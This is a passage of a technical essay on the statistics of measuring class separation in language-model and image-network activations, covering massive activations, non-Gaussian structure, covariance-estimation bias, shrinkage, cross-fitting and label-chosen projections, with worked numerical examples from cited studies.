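A few values in the residual stream are so large that no Gaussian describes them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. For a short input to LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values at a middle layer were massive. They occurred in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged 2,557, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token had massive values.

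These values work like constants built into the model. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at one layer, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early blocks. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. This pushes its activation towards a direction that a feed-forward block strongly amplifies. The amplified values stay in the residual stream until a block near the end cancels them.

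Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so even rare massive values can dominate a covariance matrix. Suppose one token in 1,000 has the values 2,557 and −1,507 in two coordinates, as is typical of LLaMA2-7B, and all other tokens are near zero there. If the remaining 4,094 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,000. The two massive coordinates contribute about 8,800, or 90% of the total. Because they become large together, nearly all of this variance lies along one direction.

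Measurements agree with this calculation. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for activations whose mean has not been subtracted. If one token's squared length is c times the combined squared length of all the others, one direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length. In LLaMA3-8B, they prevented this concentration by removing the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token.

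*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) argues instead that massive activations add little variance because they barely change between inputs. This could be true if a researcher always records the same token position, but the changes are small only relative to a huge mean. The two massive coordinates in LLaMA2-7B had standard deviations of 141 and 83 across 100 texts. Their variances add up to about 27,000, which is 26 times the total variance of all the other coordinates in the example above. In LLaMA2-13B the standard deviations were only 15 and 8, so the effect would be much smaller.

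The choice of token therefore affects whether the activations contain massive values. Marks and Tegmark's LLaMA-2-13B activations, taken at the end of each statement, should contain none, because in that model massive values occur only at the first token. In LLaMA-2-7B they can also occur at the first full stop, which in a one-sentence statement is usually the one at the end. If statements in one class more often contain an earlier full stop, for example in an abbreviation, their final full stops may less often have massive values. The fitted covariances of the two classes would then differ for a reason unrelated to truth.

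Removing the first token doesn't always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses a broader filter that discards the first few tokens and any others whose activation norms are far above the document's median. Some models may need no filter, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

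### Why normal-looking projections are not enough

Even if every coordinate is normal, the activations may not be jointly Gaussian. Let X be a standard normal number, and let Y equal X or −X with equal probability. Both are normal and their correlation is zero, so the fitted joint Gaussian is circularly symmetric. But every point lies on one of two diagonal lines, and X + Y is zero half the time.

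Checking more directions may not reveal such a problem, since most projections of high-dimensional data look roughly normal. A projection is a weighted sum of many coordinates, and sums of many weakly dependent terms tend towards a normal distribution. Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, each set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin toss. The points all lie at the corners of a hypercube, so their joint distribution is far from Gaussian, yet a typical random projection has a kurtosis of 2.994, close to the Gaussian value of 3. This effect requires that activations have similar lengths and that no small group of coordinates dominates. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* finds that the relative variation in length falls roughly as 1/√d with dimension d across seven models, so projections should look roughly normal whether or not the joint distribution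 is Gaussian.

Activations can look much less normal along concept directions than along random ones. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored individual tokens by their projection onto a concept's direction. Scores for tokens outside the concept were roughly normal. Most tokens within the concept had scores similar to these, but a minority formed a long upper tail. For one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens on average scored above the 98th percentile of tokens outside it. A Gaussian would therefore fit the concept's tokens poorly along the direction used to measure separation.

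Joint tests check for multivariate normality, which is the relevant property, but they need a lot of data. Standard ones, such as Mardia's test, require an invertible covariance matrix and therefore more samples than dimensions, as *scikit-covtest* (2026) notes. For LLaMA-2-13B, that means more than 5,120 examples per class. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) warns that in large, high-dimensional samples, Mardia's test can reject normality over departures too mild to matter. The paper instead draws fitted Gaussians over a two-dimensional t-SNE map. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can distort distances, so neat ellipses on the map are weak evidence that the original activations are Gaussian.

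Another test projects the data to fewer dimensions and compares the points' squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean with the chi-square distribution expected for a Gaussian. *Semantic Volume* (2025) does this for text embeddings and counts 90.5% of its query cases and 71.4% of its response cases as highly Gaussian. This test also needs many more examples than dimensions. If there is only one more example than dimensions, and the mean and covariance are estimated from those same examples, all the distances are equal whatever the shape of the data.

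### Classes made of several topics

Haider and colleagues found that a neuron's mean activation often differs between topics. A class such as "true statement" may cover cities, numbers and translations, so its distribution is a mixture with a separate cluster for each topic. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole class represents the distances between topics as ordinary variance.

Fitting a single Gaussian to each class can hide a real difference between the classes. Suppose each class contains two equally common topics, and the standard deviation within a topic is 0.25. False statements are centred at −5 for one topic and 5 for the other, and true statements at −4 and 6. Within each topic, the two classes are four standard deviations apart, and the Bayes error is 2.3%. Across both topics, each class has a standard deviation of about 5, so the Gaussian formula gives a separation of s = 0.2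 standard deviations and an error of 46%. Fitting each topic separately gives the correct error of 2.3%.

Fitting a Gaussian to a mixture can also exaggerate separation. Suppose class A follows N(0, 1), and class B does too, except that 10% of its examples come from another topic and follow N(10, 1). The Gaussian fitted to B has mean 1 and variance 10. The Bayes error computed from the two fitted Gaussians is 24%, but the true Bayes error is 45%, because 90% of B has the same distribution as A.

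### Which departures matter for which metric

In the earlier one-percent-outlier example, extreme values in one class inflated the covariance terms but barely changed the Bayes error. Extreme values can mislead even when they are equally common in both classes. If 1% of examples in each class are extreme and a researcher collects 100 per class, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of the two samples contains any extreme examples. The fitted covariances can then differ greatly, although the classes are identical. Extreme values can also make classes look less separable than they are. Adding the massive values from the LLaMA2-7B calculation to both classes would cut Henry's ratio of mean distance to total spread by a factor of three without making the classes any harder to separate.

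Slightly heavy tails matter only for claims of near-perfect separation. If two logistic distributions with equal variances have means three standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is 6.2%, close to the Gaussian value of 6.7%. At ten standard deviations, the logistic error is 0.012%, about 400 times the Gaussian value.

| Departure from a Gaussian | Gaussian Bhattacharyya distance and KL divergence | Mean distance divided by total spread | Classifier accuracy on fresh data |
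|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly heavy tails in both classes | Nearly right for moderate separation, too optimistic for extreme separation | Little affected | Valid |
| Rare huge values in one class | Can be far too large | Usually too small | Valid, and barely changed |
| The same well-separated topics in both classes | Can be too small | Can be too small | Valid, but a linear classifier may miss the difference |
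| Classes that differ only in dependence beyond correlation | Zero | Zero | Valid, but only a nonlinear classifier can find the difference |

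## Apparent separation caused by too few examples for the covariance

The formulas for the Bhattacharyya distance and KL divergence are exact when both classes are Gaussian, but a researcher still has to estimate the means and covariances. When activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, errors in those estimates can make two identical distributions look almost completely separate.

### Errors in the means

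Take two samples from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, with n₁ examples in one and n₂ in the other, and suppose that the researcher knows the covariance exactly. Rotate and rescale the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated, which leaves the Mahalanobis separation s unchanged. In each coordinate, the first sample mean then has variance 1/n₁ and the second has variance 1/n₂, so the difference between them has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. Since the true difference is zero, this variance is also the expected square of the observed difference. The squared separation adds up d such squares, so its expected plug-in value is

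d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

If the true separation is s instead of zero, the expected plug-in value is s² + d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes that detect references to gender, race, religion and age in a model's activations. They first tested their estimators on synthetic data where the true separation was known. With 768 dimensions, 150 examples per class and no true separation, the naive estimate of s was 3.24. The formula predicts 3.20, the square root of 768 × 2/150.

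A separation of 3.24 would imply that the classes are easy to tell apart, because two Gaussians with that separation have an AUC of 0.99 and a Bayes error of 5%. The true AUC here is 0.5 and the true Bayes error is 50%.

Repeating the study would not reveal the mistake, because fresh samples would give similar wrong values. In this example the plug-in value of s² has a standard deviation of only 0.52, so about 95% of fresh samples would give an s between 3.0 and 3.4.

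Unequal classes make the problem worse, because the smaller class dominates the sum. With 20 positive and 280 negative examples, the expected s² is 41 and the apparent separation is 6.4. The relevant sample size is also the number of independent examples, which in Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad's alphabetical split of exam subjects was closer to 8 per class than to 800.

The same bias makes differences between layers look smaller. With 150 examples per class and 768 dimensions, two layers with true separations of 1 and 2 would appear to have separations of about 3.4 and 3.8. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016), in *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, found this effect in simulated brain scans, made by treating the layers of an image network as brain regions. Noise lengthened short Mahalanobis distances much more than long ones, and heavy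 noise made all the distances long and nearly equal. The bias also distorts comparisons between models of different widths. With the same 300 examples and no signal in either model, the apparent separation would be 3.2 in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, and 4.6 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600.

### Errors in the covariance

In practice, the researcher has to estimate the covariance as well. An estimated covariance matrix exaggerates the differences between directions: its largest variances tend to be too large and its smallest too small. The Mahalanobis formula inverts the matrix, so the directions with the smallest estimated variances get the most weight. For Gaussian data and a covariance pooled over both classes, this multiplies the expected plug-in s² by

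(n₁ + n₂ − 2) / (n₁ + n₂ − d − 3).

The factor is close to 1 when there are many more examples than dimensions, and it grows without limit as d approaches the number of examples. The table shows the combined effect for two identical classes with 150 examples each. Each s is the square root of the expected s².

| Dimensions | Apparent s, covariance known | Apparent s, covariance estimated | Bayes error implied by the estimate |
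|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 150 | 1.41 | 2.01 | 16% |
| 250 | 1.83 | 4.60 | 1% |
| 768 | 3.20 | infinite | 0% |

The infinite value in the last row comes from a singular covariance matrix, one with no inverse. Once each class's mean is subtracted, 300 points in two classes can vary in at most 298 directions. The other 470 of the 768 directions have no within-class variance in the sample. Along any one of them, all the points in a class project to the same value. The two classes' values almost always differ, even with random labels, so the classes seem to be infinitely many standard deviations apart.

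Software often avoids the infinity by adding a small constant to every variance, and the constant then largely determines the answer. In this example, the part of the mean difference in the 470 empty directions has an expected squared length of 6.3. Adding 0.01 to the variances gives an apparent separation of about 25, and adding 0.000001 gives about 2,500. A pseudo-inverse avoids the problem by ignoring the empty directions, but this discards 61% of the squared mean difference on average.

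Bhattacharyya distance fails sooner because it uses a separate covariance for each class. A class with no more examples than dimensions has a covariance matrix with determinant zero. The formula divides by that determinant, so the distance is infinite if the average of the two matrices is invertible and undefined if it isn't.

### Inflation of the Bhattacharyya distance and KL divergence

Even when every matrix is invertible, the covariance term of the Bhattacharyya distance usually contributes much more false separation than the mean term. In the same coordinates as before, where the true covariance is the identity, the covariance term is approximately one sixteenth of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two sample covariances, if these are close to each other.

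With n examples per class, a sample variance has a sampling variance of about 2/n, and a sample covariance between two independent coordinates has about 1/n. Taking the difference between the two classes doubles both figures. There are d variances and d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the expected sum of squared differences is 4d/n + 2d(d − 1)/n, or 2d(d + 1)/n. Dividing by 16 gives an expected covariance term of about

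d(d + 1)/(8n).

The mean term contributes about d/(4n), so it grows with the number of dimensions, whereas the covariance term grows with its square.

For 50 dimensions and 200 examples per class, these approximations give 1.59 and 0.06, a total of 1.66. They omit higher-order terms that matter at this sample size. An exact calculation, using the known distribution of sample covariance matrices of Gaussian data, gives 1.84 and 0.07. The expected distance between two samples from the same distribution is therefore about 1.9, which corresponds to a Bhattacharyya coefficient of 0.15. Half the coefficient is the usual upper bound on the Bayes error, so a reader would conclude that an ideal classifier errs at most about 7% of the time, when it actually errs half the time.

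More data reduces the bias, but slowly. With 1,000 examples per class, the expected distance is still 0.34, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 33,000 per class. For the 5,120 coordinates of LLaMA-2-13B, even an expected distance of 0.1 would require about 33 million examples per class.

KL divergence is even more sensitive because it contains the inverse of a single class's covariance. For the same 50 dimensions and 200 examples per class, its expected value is about 9 nats when the true value is zero. With 100 examples per class, it is about 28 nats, 96% of which comes from the covariance term.

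Ponde and colleagues compared tweets with and without hate speech, using the same sample size and number of dimensions as this last case. If they fitted the covariances without regularising them, pure noise would give the covariance term about the same share as the 93% to 94% they found.

### Shrinkage

One remedy is to pull the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix that needs less data. The version that Ledoit and Wolf introduced in 2004 replaces the sample covariance S with

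(1 − λ)S + λvI,

where v is the average variance over all coordinates and I is the identity matrix. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a formula chooses it from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix. Shrinkage raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest, which counteracts the exaggeration in S. The result is invertible for any λ above zero, even with fewer examples than dimensions.

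Shrinkage does not correct errors in the means, however. The value of 3.20 already uses the exact covariance, so improving the covariance estimate cannot be relied on to remove it. The same probably applies to Hai and Li's naive estimate of 3.24. With 300 examples in 768 dimensions, an unregularised covariance would have been singular, so their finite value implies some regularisation.

Shrinkage can also hide real separation. Suppose the average variance is 1, but the classes differ only along a direction with a variance of 0.01, where their means are 0.3 apart. The true separation is 3. With λ = 0.1, the estimated variance in that direction rises to 0.109, and the separation computed from it drops to 0.91. This implies a Bayes error of 32%, but a classifier that used this direction would still achieve the true Bayes error of 6.7%.

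### Cross-fitting

The bias in the means arises because the formula squares a noisy difference, and a square cannot be negative. Hai and Li avoid this by splitting the examples into halves A and B. They estimate the difference between the class means separately in each half, estimate a Ledoit–Wolf covariance from half A, and compute

Δ̂_Aᵀ Σ̂_A⁻¹ Δ̂_B,

averaged over four random splits. If the classes don't differ, the errors in Δ̂_B are as likely to point one way as the other, whatever half A looks like. The expected product is therefore zero, even if the covariance estimate is poor.

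In the test with no true separation, cross-fitting cut the estimate of s from 3.24 to 0.50. Across the tests with many dimensions per example, the median relative error fell from 75% to 8%.

Neuroscientists use the same idea to compare patterns of brain activity. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, describe the "crossnobis" estimator, short for cross-validated Mahalanobis. A brain-imaging experiment usually consists of several separate scanning runs. The estimator first uses a shrunken estimate of the noise covariance to make the channels approximately uncorrelated. For each run, it then multiplies the difference between two conditions in that run by the difference in the remaining runs, channel by channel, and averages the products over channels and runs. The expected value matches the true squared Mahalanobis distance, apart from a multiplicative bias due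 to errors in the noise covariance. This bias matters less for false positives because it leaves a true distance of zero at zero.

A crossnobis value can be negative, which is impossible for a true squared distance. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore call these values "dissimilarities" instead of distances. They accept negative values because the estimates then scatter symmetrically around zero when two conditions do not differ. Replacing the negative values with zero would bring back an upward bias, since only the positive errors would remain. If about half of the cross-fitted values from 40 layers are negative, there is most likely little or no separation at most layers.

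Hai and Li's estimate was 0.50 rather than zero because cross-fitting removes the bias from s² but not the random error. With 768 dimensions and 75 examples per class in each half, s² from a single split would have a standard deviation of about 0.74 if the covariance were known. Averaging over four splits reduces this to 0.58, and averaging over every possible split would reduce it only to 0.52, because all the splits reuse the same 300 examples. An s of 0.50 corresponds to an s² of 0.25, which is less than half a standard deviation from zero.

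Taking the square root adds another bias, because s cannot be negative. If negative values of s² are counted as zero, the average reported s in this example would be about 0.3 even with no true separation. Researchers should therefore average and compare the signed values of s², and convert to s only at the end, if at all. Taken at face value, an s of 0.50 implies an AUC of 0.64, which could still be mistaken for evidence of a weak but real feature.

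Cross-fitting works only if the errors in the two halves are independent. A random split of the exam questions from 16 subjects would put questions from every subject in both halves. Any chance difference between the two groups of subjects would then appear in both halves and count as signal in the product. To avoid this, the researcher would have to assign each subject entirely to one half.

Language-model researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can run a model on as many unlabelled texts as they like, so they need not estimate the covariance from a small labelled set. The covariance of unlabelled activations includes the difference between the classes as well as the spread within them, but this can be corrected for if the texts contain the two classes in equal numbers. If t is the squared separation computed with this total covariance, the usual squared separation is t/(1 − t/4). The mean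 difference would still need cross-fitting.

### Cross-fitted separation in language models

Hai and Li applied their estimator to the middle layers of six models, including four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. For each attribute, they built 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in a marker, such as "man" and "woman". The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, and the AUC of a cross-validated probe rounded to 1.000 in every case. Noise in the means is a minor issue at this sample size. With 340 independent sentences per class and the 3,584 coordinates of Qwen2.5-7B, it would raise a true separation of 8.3 to about 9.5. The high AUC is also unsurprising, because the paired sentences contain different marker words.

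The estimates are less reliable as measures of the separation's size. The separations fell by roughly half when a language model paraphrased the sentences, so the regularity of the templates had inflated them. Some of the probes' AUCs on the paraphrases are below 1, so the estimates can be checked against them. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated separation of 2.8 predicts an AUC of 0.977, close to the measured 0.984. For gender in GPT-2 Large, the estimate of 9.3 predicts that a random pair of sentences would be ranked wrongly about once in 40 billion comparisons, but the measured AUC of 0.996 corresponds to once in 250.

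This gap could arise because the probe missed the best direction, because a few unusual paraphrases break the Gaussian assumption, or because errors in the covariance multiplied the estimate. Hai and Li recommend treating such a shortfall as a sign that some assumption has failed. A large cross-fitted s shows that the class means really differ, but measuring how well the classes can be told apart still requires testing a classifier on new examples.

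### Covariance estimation in hallucination detection

Errors in the covariance affect classifiers as well as distances. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied how much these errors matter for probes that detect false or unsupported answers. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. They gave each model ready-made factual and hallucinated answers and recorded the activation at the last token, a vector of about 4,000 numbers. They trained classifiers on four fifths of the data and scored them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for scoring.

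Their three main classifiers are all linear, and they differ in how they deal with correlations between coordinates.

| Classifier | Average AUC over nine model–dataset pairs | Equivalent s for Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between class means | 0.834 | 1.4 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with a Ledoit–Wolf covariance | 0.920 | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 | 2.4 |

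The projection ignores the covariance. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the same mean difference but multiplies it by the inverse covariance, which reduces the weight of noisy or redundant directions. The covariance alone therefore accounts for the increase in AUC from 0.834 to 0.920, which is 73% of the gap between the projection and logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that elaborate detectors seem necessary mostly because a covariance is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Consistent with this, a small neural network's AUC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in every case, and none of twelve other designs did better.

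Shrinkage was essential here because each training set from the smallest dataset had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates, so the ordinary covariance matrix had no inverse. Held-out scoring was essential too. With 4,135 examples divided equally between the classes, a plug-in estimate would give a separation of about 2.0 even if factual and hallucinated answers had identical distributions and the covariance were known. LDA's real held-out AUC of 0.920 implies the same separation. When Lee and colleagues trained on random labels, their held-out AUC was 0.500, the value expected by chance.

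Their whitening experiment shows the harm of relying on a poor covariance estimate. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same estimated variance. This would simplify the problem if the true covariance were used, but whitening with an estimate cut the AUC of logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790, worse than ignoring the covariance completely. Whitening most magnifies the directions with the smallest estimated variances, which contain much of the estimation error. The penalty in logistic regression normally keeps the weights on these directions small, but after whitening it restricts them no more than the others.

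Lee and colleagues also found that removing the mean-difference direction from the activations reduced the AUC to 0.499, which they take as proof that the direction is necessary. This is weak evidence, because removing that direction gives the two classes the same mean in the training data, and a linear classifier then can't learn to separate them. The AUC would be near 0.5 for almost any concept. The result doesn't show that the useful information lies along a single direction, and the gain from 0.834 to 0.920 shows that the best direction differs from the mean-difference direction.

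The remaining gap of 0.032 between LDA and logistic regression is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues suggest that the activations may not be Gaussian, and their tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine cases. The excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, ranged from −1.1 to 0.2. The lowest value is close to the −1.2 of a uniform distribution, so the departure from normality is sometimes large, though it doesn't involve heavy tails. But the tests don't establish that this departure causes the gap. Another possible cause is the choice of λ, because the Ledoit–Wolf formula sets it to estimate the covariance matrix well, and a different value may classify better.

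These results come from answers that somebody else wrote, and they may not apply to a model's own mistakes. In a pilot with 817 examples, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.943 on ready-made answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they applied the mean-difference direction from those answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated, the AUC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of that size. Directions from different datasets were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.12. Noise in the estimated directions could explain some of these differences, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.943 to chance.

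They also report that in Qwen2.5-7B, pushing activations along the mean-difference direction made the model's answers to multiple-choice questions less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful. The direction therefore affects behaviour in that setting, but it fails as a general detector of hallucinations.

### Overlap between representations of number

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, use a Bhattacharyya estimate with several of these safeguards. They showed image networks 18,000 pictures of black and white dots to test whether training on photographs separates the total number of dots from the proportion that are white. The pictures covered 495 combinations of black and white dots. They fitted a Gaussian to the network's responses to each combination, then averaged the Bhattacharyya coefficient over all pairs of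 combinations. They call this average the overlap.

To calculate it, they divided the pictures into three parts. They used two parts to find a subspace of three or four dimensions that captures number and proportion, then projected the responses to the third part into it. The subspace is therefore not fitted to chance patterns in the responses they score. Using so few dimensions also removes most of the inflation, and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage keeps the covariance matrices invertible.

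Some bias remains because each combination's mean and covariance come from the same held-out responses, with only about 12 per fit on average. Two combinations with identical Gaussian distributions should have an overlap of 1. With 12 responses per fit and no shrinkage, the estimated overlap would be about 0.79 in three dimensions and 0.68 in four. Even if shrinkage removed all the error in the covariances, errors in the means would still limit the overlap to about 0.94 and 0.92. The published overlaps are therefore probably too low, by an amount that depends on how well shrinkage works.

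This bias is too small to explain the main finding. For AlexNet, an older image network, the overlap was 0.083 after training on photographs and 0.561 after training on images of random noise. Sampling error adds a roughly constant amount to each distance, which multiplies each overlap by a roughly constant factor. Dividing both overlaps by 0.79 to correct for this gives about 0.11 and 0.71, so the difference between them remains. The factor could differ somewhat between networks, because the strength of shrinkage depends on the shape of their responses.

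The bias could be more serious in a control analysis. Cho and colleagues report finding the same pattern when they separately analysed three sets of pictures, which controlled for dot size, total area and spatial extent. If the sets were the same size and the researchers again divided the data into three parts, they fitted each Gaussian to about four responses. Four points in four dimensions always have a singular covariance matrix, so the estimated shape would depend heavily on the shrinkage formula.

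A test that fits no Gaussians supports their conclusion. Cho and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify each picture's combination of number and proportion, grouped into 195 classes, and tested them on new pictures. Training the networks on photographs raised accuracy in all 12, from 10.4% to 17.5% in AlexNet and from 5.4% to 19.9% in ResNet-50.

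## Apparent separation caused by projecting to a few dimensions

If a researcher uses the labels to choose the dimensions for a projection, a single dimension can contain all the sampling error of the full space. Reducing activations to ten dimensions may therefore not solve the problem of having too few examples, even though ten coordinates have far fewer variances and covariances to estimate than 4,096.

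### What a projection can change

A projection replaces the d coordinates of an activation with k weighted sums of them. If a researcher fixes the weights in advance, the projection cannot increase the true separation between two classes. Any classifier that works on the k sums also works on the full activation, since it can compute the sums first. The projection therefore cannot lower the Bayes error or raise the true Bhattacharyya distance, KL divergence or Mahalanobis separation.

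If a metric rises anyway, it may be because a probe with ten inputs overfits less than one with 4,096 and so can be more accurate on new examples. Or the metric may have been a poor measure of separability in the full space. In the earlier example with one informative coordinate and 5,119 noisy ones, keeping only the informative coordinate would raise Henry's ratio from 0.04 to 3 without changing the Bayes error. Both kinds of rise are legitimate, but it is a mistake to choose the weights using the labels of the same examples that the metric then scores.

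### Directions chosen with the labels

The simplest label-based projection is onto the line through the two class means. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the labels are meaningless. With 100 examples per class, the earlier formula d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) gives a squared distance of about 82 between the sample means, so they lie about 9 apart. The standard deviation within each class is about 1 along this line, as it is along any other, so the projected classes are about nine standard deviations apart. For Gaussians, that would imply a Bayes error of about three in a million. The gap vanishes on new examples because the line was chosen without using them.

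The plot looks trustworthy because it shows 200 points in one dimension, where chance would normally separate the means by only about 0.14 standard deviations. A t-test on the projected values gives t = 64, the square root of the number of coordinates. With 10,000 examples per class, the gap between the means shrinks to 0.9 standard deviations, but its standard error shrinks by the same factor, so t is still about 64.

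Biologists found the same problem in between-group PCA, which projects data onto the few dimensions that contain the group means. The projection keeps all the variation between group means but only a small part of the variation within groups. *Seeing distinct groups where there are none* (Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf, 2019) drew 120 simulated individuals from a single distribution and divided them into three groups of 40. The groups looked more distinct as the number of measurements rose from 12 to 360. By the calculation above, two group means would be about 0.8 standard deviations apart with 12 independent measurements and 4.2 with 360.

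The effect was weaker when Cardini and colleagues simulated data with the correlations found in real marmot jaws and monkey skulls. Language-model activations are also correlated, which somewhat reduces the false separation. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions, roughly replaces d in the calculation. With a participation ratio of 100 and 100 examples per class, the false separation would be about 1.4 instead of 9. Discriminant analysis removes this reduction because it rescales every direction to the same estimated variance. Rohlf (2020) shows that discriminant analysis plots separate identical groups even more than between-group PCA plots do.

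A natural remedy is to compute the axes without using the examples they will display. *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots* (Cardini and Polly, 2020) examines this approach for biological data.

### A reasoning subspace scored on its own concepts

Yuan and Su (*Beyond Language*, 2026) looked for a part of the activation space that represents a type of reasoning regardless of the form it is written in. They took 18 concepts, such as modus ponens, and wrote three instances of each in six forms, including English, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged each concept's activations over all forms and instances, then ran PCA on the 18 averages to find a ten-dimensional subspace.

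To measure how well activations group by concept, they computed the rank correlation between the distance separating two texts and whether the texts share a concept. In GPT-2 XL the correlation rose from 0.100 in the full space to 0.317 in the subspace. They also fitted the subspace to some of the concepts and scored it on the rest. The highest possible correlation depends on the number of concepts (0.39 for 18 concepts and 0.81 for three), so raw correlations are not comparable when the number of concepts differs. The table converts them to AUCs, where the AUC is the probability that a pair of texts with different concepts is further apart than a pair with the same concept.

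| Model | Full space | Subspace, scored on the concepts used to fit it | Subspace, scored on held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.76–0.81 |

Independent noise with as many coordinates as GPT-2 XL would also give an AUC close to 1 in the middle column, so those values are weak evidence. On held-out concepts, GPT-2 XL keeps up to about half of the increase, and the other two models keep much less. We would expect some loss even if the subspace is real, because directions that distinguish some concepts may not distinguish others. Fitting the subspace to two instances of each concept and scoring the third would test for overfitting more directly.

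Yuan and Su also trained probes on the held-out concepts and compared their accuracy with 5.6%, the chance level for 18 concepts. If a probe chose among only three held-out concepts, guessing would score 33%, and the 38% reported for GPT-2 XL would be barely better than chance. With nine held-out concepts, guessing would score 11%, so the 29% in that test is more convincing.

### Unsupervised PCA and the number of components

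Ordinary PCA ignores the labels, so it does not favor directions where the classes differ by chance. The inflation therefore depends on k, the number of components kept, rather than on d. For Gaussian data with no true difference, 50 examples per class, and a covariance estimated from those same examples, keeping 10 components gives an apparent separation of about 0.7, and keeping 50 gives 2.0.

The usual rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance does little to prevent apparent separation. A hundred examples vary in at most 99 directions. If the activations are independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, the sample variances in those directions are fairly similar, so reaching 95% takes about 93 of them. The apparent separation is then about 9.5. In a model with massive activations, the same rule could keep a single component, since Delisle and Tan found one direction with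 up to 99.9% of the variance.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad use the 95% rule more safely because they divide the squared distance between the means by the total variance within the two classes, without inverting a covariance matrix. With n independent examples per class and no true difference between the classes, the expected value of this ratio is about 1/n, however many components the researcher keeps.

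Choosing the number of components, k, that gives the best separation is another form of selection. In-sample Mahalanobis separation never falls when a component is added, so this rule would always choose the largest k available. Held-out accuracy is also too high if the same data are used to choose k and report the result, as happens when picking the best of many layers. With 100 test examples and no signal, the best of ten independent accuracies would average about 58%. Choosing k within the training data avoids this bias.

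Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, study how three language models represent quantities in arithmetic problems, such as a digit of the answer. They choose the number of dimensions for each quantity by keeping only the directions along which the average activations differ more than they do under 99% of random relabellings. The median number kept was nine, but the largest was 199, so a fixed choice of ten would have been too small for some quantities.

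### A low-rank covariance with a small constant

A researcher can also keep the remaining directions by estimating the covariance along the top k and assigning a constant variance c to all the others. The choice of c determines the measured separation, as does the constant that software adds to a singular matrix. If the classes don't differ, the squared separation is roughly the squared length of the mean difference outside the top k directions, divided by c.

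If two classes of 50 examples each are drawn from the same independent noise, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, their true separation is zero. With 20 directions retained, the squared difference between the sample means averages 0.04 in each of the remaining 4,076 directions, or 163 in total. Assigning each of those directions a variance of c = 1 gives an apparent separation of √163, about 13, and c = 0.01 gives about 128. Ignoring them gives only about 0.12, because with so few examples the top 20 sample variances average about 52 instead of 1.

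Such constants are common. *Compression Hacking* (2025), for example, adds the same constant to every variance in a covariance matrix of word representations so that the matrix has full rank.

The constant can also change the direction of a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses it to move gradually from discriminant analysis, when the constant is small, to the plain mean difference, when it is large. The paper scales the constant by the total variance, so that its values are comparable between models. But this scaling would not remove the false separation. In the noise example, a constant equal to the average variance is c = 1, which still gives 13.

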